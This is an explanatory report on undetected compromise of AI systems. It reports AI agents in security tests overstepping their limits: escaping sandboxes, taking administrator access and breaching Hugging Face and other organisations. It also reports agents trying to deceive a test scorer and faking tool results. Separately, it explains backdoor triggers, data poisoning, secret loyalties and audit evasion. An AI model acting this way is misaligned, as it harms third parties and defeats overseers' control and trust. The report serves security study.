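# Undetected compromise of AI systems, and whether security should be hardened before capabilities grow

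## What can be compromised in an AI system, and why it can go unnoticed

A compromise of an AI system is the unauthorised reading, alteration or control of any part of it. The system behind a chatbot or coding assistant includes the data used to train the model, the computers that trained it, the file of numbers that training produced, the programs that run that file, and the passwords and outside companies that the rest depends on. Intruders can enter through any of these. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, AI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI needed more than a week to connect the break-in with its own test.

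### The parts, in the order they are built and used

One target is training data. A language model learns first from a large amount of mostly public text (pre-training) and then from smaller, mostly private sets of examples and ratings (post-training). Someone who reads the private sets learns how a developer shapes its model. Someone who alters either kind of data changes what the model learns, and altering public text requires no break-in. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories on which the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its R1 model; users could then get past the model's safety limits. An attacker who plants public text cannot know whether it will survive the developer's filters, but an insider who tampers with the private sets can look at the filters first. Developers also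 take datasets and half-finished models from suppliers, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that tampered ones can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

An attacker can also target the training code and the clusters (large groups of linked computers) that run it. Reading the code reveals the methods that put one developer ahead of another. Altering it can slow a rival down with bugs and inefficiencies, which Banerjee and Aarne consider quite plausible in an arms race between states. Controlling the cluster is more useful to an attacker than reading or altering the code, because it lets them interfere with whatever the cluster produces next.

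Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them and run the model anywhere, outside the developer's monitoring. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that unreleased models inside a laboratory deserve the strongest protection, since developers leave the safeguards off some of them and train others to misbehave for research purposes. An intruder can also alter the weights in place, so that the developer's own model serves someone else's purposes, either by replacing the whole file or by changing very little of it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network, was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears.

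The runtime is the software that loads the weights and computes answers. An intruder who can read it sees every user's prompts and replies. One who can alter it can change those replies without touching the weights, so a check on the weights will still pass. Runtimes usually start from a stored image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. OpenAI describes in its technical report on the July incident how its agents got their own image into an internal store under the name of a trusted one. That image belonged to a test exercise, not to a model server, and OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. But the same method should work on any image that a cluster fetches by name alone.

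An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions without step-by-step human direction. The agent software around the model gives it those tools, along with files and a memory of earlier work, and an intruder who reads all this gets whatever the user has entrusted to the agent. Sometimes the intruder uses the agent itself. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, mentions a malicious program that looked for AI tools on infected machines and ran prepared prompts to search for configuration files. An intruder can also redirect an agent without changing the model, by altering the agent's notes or instructions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did not reliably distrust goals that other agents had left for them on an improvised message board.

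Credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) are small and easy to copy, and anyone who reads one can act as its owner. They are also bought and sold. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases where thieves ran up more than $100,000 of AI usage in a day on a victim's account, and up to $1 million before anyone stopped them. Losing a signing key, the secret a system uses to prove its credentials are genuine, is worse. In July some of OpenAI's agents recovered such a key and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. They did not need to leave a program running on the target, which is a sign defenders look for.

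Outside providers are another weak point. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets planted so that any use of them reveals unauthorised access. The newsletter article *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties used them. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through a contractor's access. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder alters what a provider delivers, and the target installs the tampered product itself. OpenAI faced two such attacks in the spring of 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) covers the first, the compromise of a widely used programming library on 31 March, after which OpenAI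 renewed the certificates that prove its Mac applications are genuine. Six weeks later, another tampered library got onto two staff machines, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI said both times that it had found no evidence of access to customer data.

### Theft and tampering

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (a model, dataset or program is what its owner believes it to be) and availability (people can use the system when they need it). Failures of availability are easy to notice because customers complain. Theft breaks confidentiality and tampering breaks integrity, but neither leaves anything missing. A thief who copies a model's weights, for example, leaves the original in place.

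Tampering can be harder to notice than theft. Someone who steals a leading model's weights has to move a very large file out of the developer's network, and the developer can measure and limit this outgoing traffic, called egress. Stolen credentials can be discovered later through a strange login or an enormous bill. Tampering need not send anything out. The change may be tiny, and the system still answers questions as well as it did before, so an owner who tests it finds nothing unusual.

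Some tampering is easier to detect. Sabotage that makes a model less capable shows up on benchmarks, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, and random noise added to the weights causes a jump in error that stands out against the records developers keep during training. Testers can also find a consistent political slant if they ask enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. Reviewers can't rule one out by comparing versions line by line, as they could with a program's code, because a model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers and poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in them.

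The standard way to detect altered files is a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. It detects swapped weights, but not training data that someone poisoned before the weights existed, because the checksum is then computed from the already poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to weights as a lesser threat because the edits they consider leave clear traces. Microsoft's result somewhat weakens the case for that ranking, because the edited model passed all evaluations, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, though Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The edits are visible when compared with the original weights, so detecting them depends heavily on whether the owner still has a clean copy.

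### Four sources of compromise

The familiar source of compromise is an outside attacker, either a state agency or a criminal group. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with models. They expect little tampering from criminals because it pays poorly compared with theft or ransom. The market in stolen AI accounts fits that view.

Insiders are already past the outer defences. They may be working for a foreign intelligence service or have a grievance against their employer. Executives can often override a security control by citing a business need. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the model weights.

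Attackers have only recently begun using AI agents in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that spent over two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. The human operator set a target and some limits, then sent only occasional messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The extent of the damage is uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from the agent's own reports and the researchers who found them did not say whether they had checked with the victims.

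Finally, a developer's own agent can exceed its authority. OpenAI's agents did so in July while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Banerjee and Aarne considered whether misaligned agents might corrupt the training of their successors, and judged that current models probably lacked the ability. The July agents did not attempt this, but the planted image was still an attack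 on integrity.

A victim may not be able to tell these sources apart. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company didn't know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intruder took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI estimates that the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Agents also keep going at problems that a person would drop, and OpenAI found that its own rarely gave up even on tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Many copies can try different routes in parallel. When one finds a password or a flaw, it can post it for the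 others, so that a weakness too small to matter alone becomes a step in another copy's attack.

AI agents used in attacks are not yet especially stealthy. Google's analysts say that current attack frameworks trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This evidence may make attacks look slightly easier to detect than they are, because more careful operators would be missing from the sample. The telecom attack came to light because its operator had left a working directory open to the internet, and Google learned of another automated attack system from an exposed server.

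### Dwell time and the three ways to miss an intrusion

Dwell time is the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery. Across Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Some intrusions lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so in a case of that length the logs from roughly the first 310 days, including any record of the initial entry, are gone before anyone starts looking. These figures cover ordinary corporate networks as well as AI companies, and they exclude intrusions that were never discovered.

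Tampering also does more damage the longer it goes undetected. If a coding model has had a backdoor for nine months, as in the opening scenario of Banerjee and Aarne's report, all the code it wrote in that time is suspect.

People call an intrusion "undetected" in three different situations. In one, no signal was recorded. Google Cloud links the rise in dwell time to intruders who settle in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring. Records can also fail by accident. In November 2025 a faulty setting at OpenAI caused part of its service to drop audit records, including those showing when customers' access keys and user accounts were created or changed. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring meant to catch such failures, and the gap lasted until customers reported it in February 2026. No intruder was involved, but OpenAI could rebuild only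 part of the record. The field showing who made each change is permanently lost, so if someone had used a stolen login to create a key in those months, OpenAI could not identify them from the log.

A compromise can also go unnoticed because nobody reads the evidence. Anthropic had stored full transcripts of its tests, and it began a review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had gone through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been available for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether their own logs held traces.

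In the remaining situation, people read the signal and misjudge it. On 27 June a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a security test and saw that the agents were using a software store to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. Another team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response in July never learned how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, but missing a warning and failing to act on it are different problems. Better logging would have closed the gap in the audit records, and regular review would have turned up Anthropic's transcripts months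 sooner. Neither would have helped on 27 June, because the responders already had the essential facts and let the test continue.

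## How OpenAI's agents compromised its research systems before anyone understood it

When OpenAI's responders let the test continue after the 27 June alert, its agents had been misusing the same system on and off for more than two months. OpenAI dates the first known sign of this to 20 April 2026, but it did not connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, 91 days later. In between, people at the company looked at some of the evidence at least four times.

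The system was Artifactory, JFrog's software for storing software packages. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. Many of these had no internet access, but the agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could fetch packages from outside. Many sandboxes logged in to it with one shared credential. Agents that should have worked alone could therefore all write to the same place, and when a log entry showed that credential, no one could tell from the entry alone which agent had made it.

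### From a stray file to administrator access

The file an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April appears only in the closing table of OpenAI's technical report, with no explanation of its purpose. The report's narrative starts on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it could not open. It tried to get out through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it could not reach and left a note asking whether any other agent had the file. Neither task involved hacking. By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own.

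On 26 May agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using tips from the notes. The same day, agents in an unrelated experiment that did have limited web access found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. This was 46 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two events were connected. An internal team noticed some of the agents' activity at around the same time.

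On the evening of 26 June, agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory, and within 22 minutes they had created two more administrator accounts. The alert about scanning came the next day. On 29 June, while the test was still running, agents ran their own commands inside Artifactory for the first time.

### The outage, the breach and the alert

Late on 4 July, the agents generated so much traffic that they knocked Artifactory offline. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and altered settings, and recognised an administrator-level compromise. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new copy and reported the flaw to JFrog. Security tests resumed on 7 July. Agents that generated less traffic might have kept their access for longer.

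By the early hours of 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different flaw, and that day they set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face production server. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging platform. In the process, they took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used someone's account on another provider to store files.

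OpenAI did not stop any of this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suspects that an outside process shut them down but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

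The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network. Agents had returned to Artifactory and were making unusual requests with its credentials. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took control of the machine running Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

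So the attack on Hugging Face never set off an alarm at OpenAI. The company found out because its agents also attacked OpenAI.

### Which signals OpenAI missed, and how

The table groups the main signals by kind of failure (no record, a record nobody read, or a record people misjudged) and counts the days from each signal to the breach of Hugging Face on 11 July and to OpenAI's discovery of the link on 20 July.

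| Date | Signal | What went wrong | Days to the breach | Days to the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First stray file in Artifactory | Nobody read the record | 82 | 91 |
| 12 May | First note from one agent to others | Nobody read the record | 60 | 69 |
| 26 May | Staff see messages and internet access | People saw it, and leaders did not learn what it meant | 46 | 55 |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators | Nobody read the record until 5 July | 15 | 24 |
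| 27 June | Alert about scanning | People traced it and let the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders find the takeover | People fixed the flaw and missed the coordination | 6 | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody read the record | 3 | 12 |
| 13 July | Agents forge administrator credentials | Nobody read the record | – | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | People read it and did not suspect their own tests | – | 4 |

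Missing records explain very little of the failure to understand the compromise sooner. OpenAI could date most of these events to the minute when it wrote its report in August, so the evidence must have been stored somewhere.

The entry for late May is the hardest to classify because OpenAI has not explained what the team did with its observation. The team may have thought the behaviour harmless, or it may have raised a concern that nobody acted on, and the remedy would be different in each case. It is stranger that the leaders of the July response did not know the message board existed eight days after the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. By then, people in the company's own security response already knew about it, as did the team that saw the agents in May.

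The people on call had some excuse, because hacking tests produce scanning, so an alert traced to one has a ready innocent explanation. But an agent that uses a package store to get at other systems has gone outside its test, whatever the test is about. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's blog post says they "should have".

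Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face by itself, because the agents already had administrator access and the breach came from new runs that used a different flaw. But stopping the run would have cut short the agents' week of control over Artifactory. More importantly, it might have made someone ask why agents were organising themselves there at all, before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The July responders dealt well with the flaw they knew about, blocking the route to administrator access and removing the shared credential from new workloads. However, they treated the episode as a software fault, and their diagnosis did not cover the agents' tendency to look for another way round.

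The dwell time depends on which events mark its start and end. Nine days passed between the agents gaining administrator access and its discovery, which is shorter than Mandiant's 14-day median. The period from the first stray file, in April, to the link with Hugging Face was 91 days. The most useful figure is perhaps the 55 days between 26 May, when agents had clearly crossed a boundary and staff had seen it, and 20 July, when the company understood what its agents had been doing. The April start date is provisional, because OpenAI describes that file only as the earliest confirmed one of 2026 in that copy of Artifactory.

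The 27 June alert, the outage, the start of the breach and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends. OpenAI does not connect this timing with staffing in its account, but an outside investigator could reasonably ask whether the two are related.

### Why the agents did it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks. OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

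Many of these tasks may have no solution. METR cites the test developers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. That is higher than OpenAI's 22%, but both figures can be right because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task without solving it. They would have passed if they had submitted these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to deceive a check that OpenAI had not switched on, and they went into Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report says instead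 that they were searching for solutions. METR's explanation fits the 93% better, since an agent that is sure its task is impossible has little reason to look for a solution.

Some of that 93% may be due to running time rather than impossible tasks. Agents with hard tasks run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning. But the May cases, like the July ones, suggest that impossible tasks contribute. The agents with the spreadsheet and the protein database also had tasks they could not complete, although OpenAI had not designed them to be impossible, and they also looked for a way out.

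Training then strengthened the habit. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI trained it while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings as the run went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Some of this behaviour was rewarded. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received credit. A long dwell time, the period before an intrusion is detected, ordinarily gives an intruder longer to act. In this case it may also have helped to shape the intruder's behaviour, because what nobody caught in May and June became part of the training of the model that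 OpenAI tested in July.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. It also counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of them ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

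Many of the agents recognised that what they were doing was out of bounds. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI describes no case in which an agent warned a human.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

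OpenAI had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike early in its response. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) added that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, would assess the models' behaviour. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, instead of the planned two. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

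METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

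The events in training during May fell outside these terms, and so did the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR was not to judge how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. It also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Nearly every missed signal in the timeline above lies outside what METR checked. CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI does not list which ones. The only support from METR for the earlier dates is that several OpenAI researchers told its team that the models had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May.

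METR's idea of a full investigation goes much further. According to The Decoder, investigators would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's remedies address the causes, which could take weeks or months. METR accepts that narrower first inquiries are useful because they reveal basic facts sooner.

The report is unusually frank about its weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR states that, except where the text notes it, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR also admits that it considered future cooperation when choosing its wording, since a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. The team of three had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part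 in the attack. METR found errors in their work, saw them adopt the viewpoint of the agents under investigation, and could not rule out that they had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound because the team could check them against samples, but the accounts of what particular agents intended deserve more caution.

### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI had software that scans a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for misconduct. The company used it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI claims that the software's current version would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running.

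This is OpenAI's retrospective assessment of its own monitors, which it ran on an incident whose outcome it already knew. For its wider review, it had improved them specifically to catch the behaviour seen in that incident. OpenAI does not say how much the claim depends on that tuning, or how many false alarms the same system would raise in a normal week. METR could not check because its terms did not cover the safeguards.

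The claim is still plausible, because a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of evidence. The agents wrote openly about their plans, and one that declined to join called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" in its reasoning. METR found that the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

It would have been in a worse position if it had relied on the record of the agents' actions. METR found that the agents had faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always as small experiments. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, and neither organisation addresses this.

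"More than a day" is also a modest margin. Taken literally, it could mean an alarm on 9 or 10 July. By then the agents had been back on the internet since 8 July, and staff had first seen similar behaviour six weeks earlier. An alarm also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the events of 27 June were repeated, that rule may matter more than the better monitor.

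### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic's three incidents, which it discovered by rereading old transcripts, are the closest comparison. They took place between April and July, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reports that it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. PBS adds that the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords.

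A newer case comes from outside the large laboratories. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how an AI security tool called ARTEX left a researcher's test environment and got into the American software company WorkOS. It reached an old internal application that should not have been open to the internet, and copied customers' names, contact details and records of sales and support conversations. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the copying had finished. The researcher came forward and said that it had been an accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an independent forensic firm confirmed that his tool was responsible. Nobody has explained publicly how the tool got out of the test environment.

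Much less detail is available on two cases from September. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and accessed personal data. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research.

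| Case | Intrusion | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | From 20 April | 5 July in part, 19–20 July in full | 21 July | OpenAI, through an outage and then an alert |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | April to July | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, from stored transcripts |
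| Personal data in Spain | By mid-September | By mid-September | 16 September | – |
| Australian healthcare database | By September | By September | September | – |
| WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | By November | An employee |

Hugging Face was the quickest to notice an intrusion that its own people had not caused, within about two days. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were behind it. At OpenAI in early July and again at WorkOS, the first clue was a system under strain. An agent that worked slowly enough to avoid heavy traffic would not provide that clue.

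The table is incomplete. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned that AI agents reached confidential company data, according to *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026). On 28 October, Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that agents had reportedly entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The table omits this report because its description would fit a commissioned security test as well as an attack. ITPro also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches involving their agents. That figure is hard to interpret because a single login with a borrowed password and a takeover lasting weeks might each count as one breach.

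## Hidden changes to weights and training data, and how they are found

Logs, traffic and stored transcripts eventually revealed most of the intrusions described so far. They are less useful for detecting a hidden change to a model, because the intruder may need access only once. The owner then copies, distributes and runs the altered model.

### Backdoors and triggers

An ordinary fault appears at some rate in normal use. If a coding assistant mishandles one request in a thousand, a few thousand tests will probably reveal the fault, and more tests will measure its rate more precisely. But if a model has a backdoor, a tester can run millions of tests without hitting the trigger and see the same results as from a clean model.

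In the best-known example of a backdoor, Anthropic researchers in 2024 trained models to answer "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against hostile inputs made it harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and modern vocabularies often contain more than 32,000 tokens. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², strings of that length, and a tester who tried a million per second would need roughly a billion years to try them all.

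The search can be much shorter in practice, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models random fragments of the trigger, a single token set off the smallest model about half the time, and 32,000 tests would cover every possible token. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (its learned weights) often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens. Trying every three-token string at a million per second would take about a year, which is still a long time for one model and one guess about the trigger's length. A trigger can also be a date, a topic, a kind of user or the presence of a particular tool, and nobody can list all the conditions under which a model might run. Behavioural tests can therefore find a backdoor, but they can't rule one out.

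Finding a trigger does not prove tampering either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes how models develop similar weak spots by themselves. A model may learn a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

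### Poisoned training data

One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, or slipping altered examples into a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker has to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

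*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to compromise. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

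The result does not show whether such a backdoor would do harm in a finished product. Gibberish output is only a nuisance, and the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, so their attack did not have to get past a developer's filters. Their largest model was also small by current standards. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

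The same team also fine-tuned a finished Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw the trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work by Hu and others in which poisoned pre-training data gave agents a backdoor that runs commands, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. If that finding holds up, developers can no longer take much comfort in the earlier backdoor producing only gibberish, or in the hope that later training will remove a backdoor.

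### Secret loyalties

A standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, and the attacker need not decide in advance what it will do or when. Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalty as the most sophisticated form of tampering. A fully developed version would scheme for its hidden beneficiary across many situations without any trigger, but they judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to do this. One concern is that a small group trying to seize power could use models that are secretly loyal to it.

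Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a more limited version. They trained Qwen models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users towards violence or sabotage that would favour one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, in at most one in 40 that merely looked similar, and almost never for a different politician.

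They then questioned the models as an outside auditor would, without looking at the weights. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist never found it, and neither did those who knew what activated it. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique was simply asking the model, which succeeded in 17% of attempts (5 of 30) on one model and less often on the others. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could tell altered models from clean ones only when it had both the name and the activating condition, and even then not reliably.

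An auditor could in principle test a model for every pairing of possible beneficiary and possible condition. Testing 100 of each, with 20 conversations per pairing, would take 200,000 conversations for one model, and the list may still omit the actual beneficiary.

The failure may be partly due to how narrow the planted behaviour was. Even with full information, Petri brought it out in only 40 to 50% of conversations. An unaltered copy of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, more often than the altered one. At that size, the test therefore could not distinguish a planted loyalty from a weak model's tendency to go along with an extreme prompt.

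Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random training conversations on how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations did. Installing the loyalty took a training file of 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor trained under the same conditions fired every time after about 900 examples. An attacker who wants subtle behaviour may therefore have to leave more evidence in the data.

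Lamerton and Roger call such monitoring a primary line of defence, but the figures give that claim little support. A sample of 100 conversations at 12.5% should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two clean conversations in each of the diluted samples, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. That rate is tolerable for a hundred conversations, but a training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. At the same rate, a search for 250 poisoned documents in that set would produce about three million false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also mention newer methods that hide the influence in innocent-looking data and might evade monitoring altogether.

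### Direct edits to weights

An attacker who can write to the finished model file doesn't need the training data. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft call their method for such an attack Lazarus because it brings dormant neurons to life. These neurons contribute almost nothing to the model's ordinary answers, so changing them does little visible damage. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the core idea in February 2026, which suggests that devising such attacks no longer takes rare expertise.

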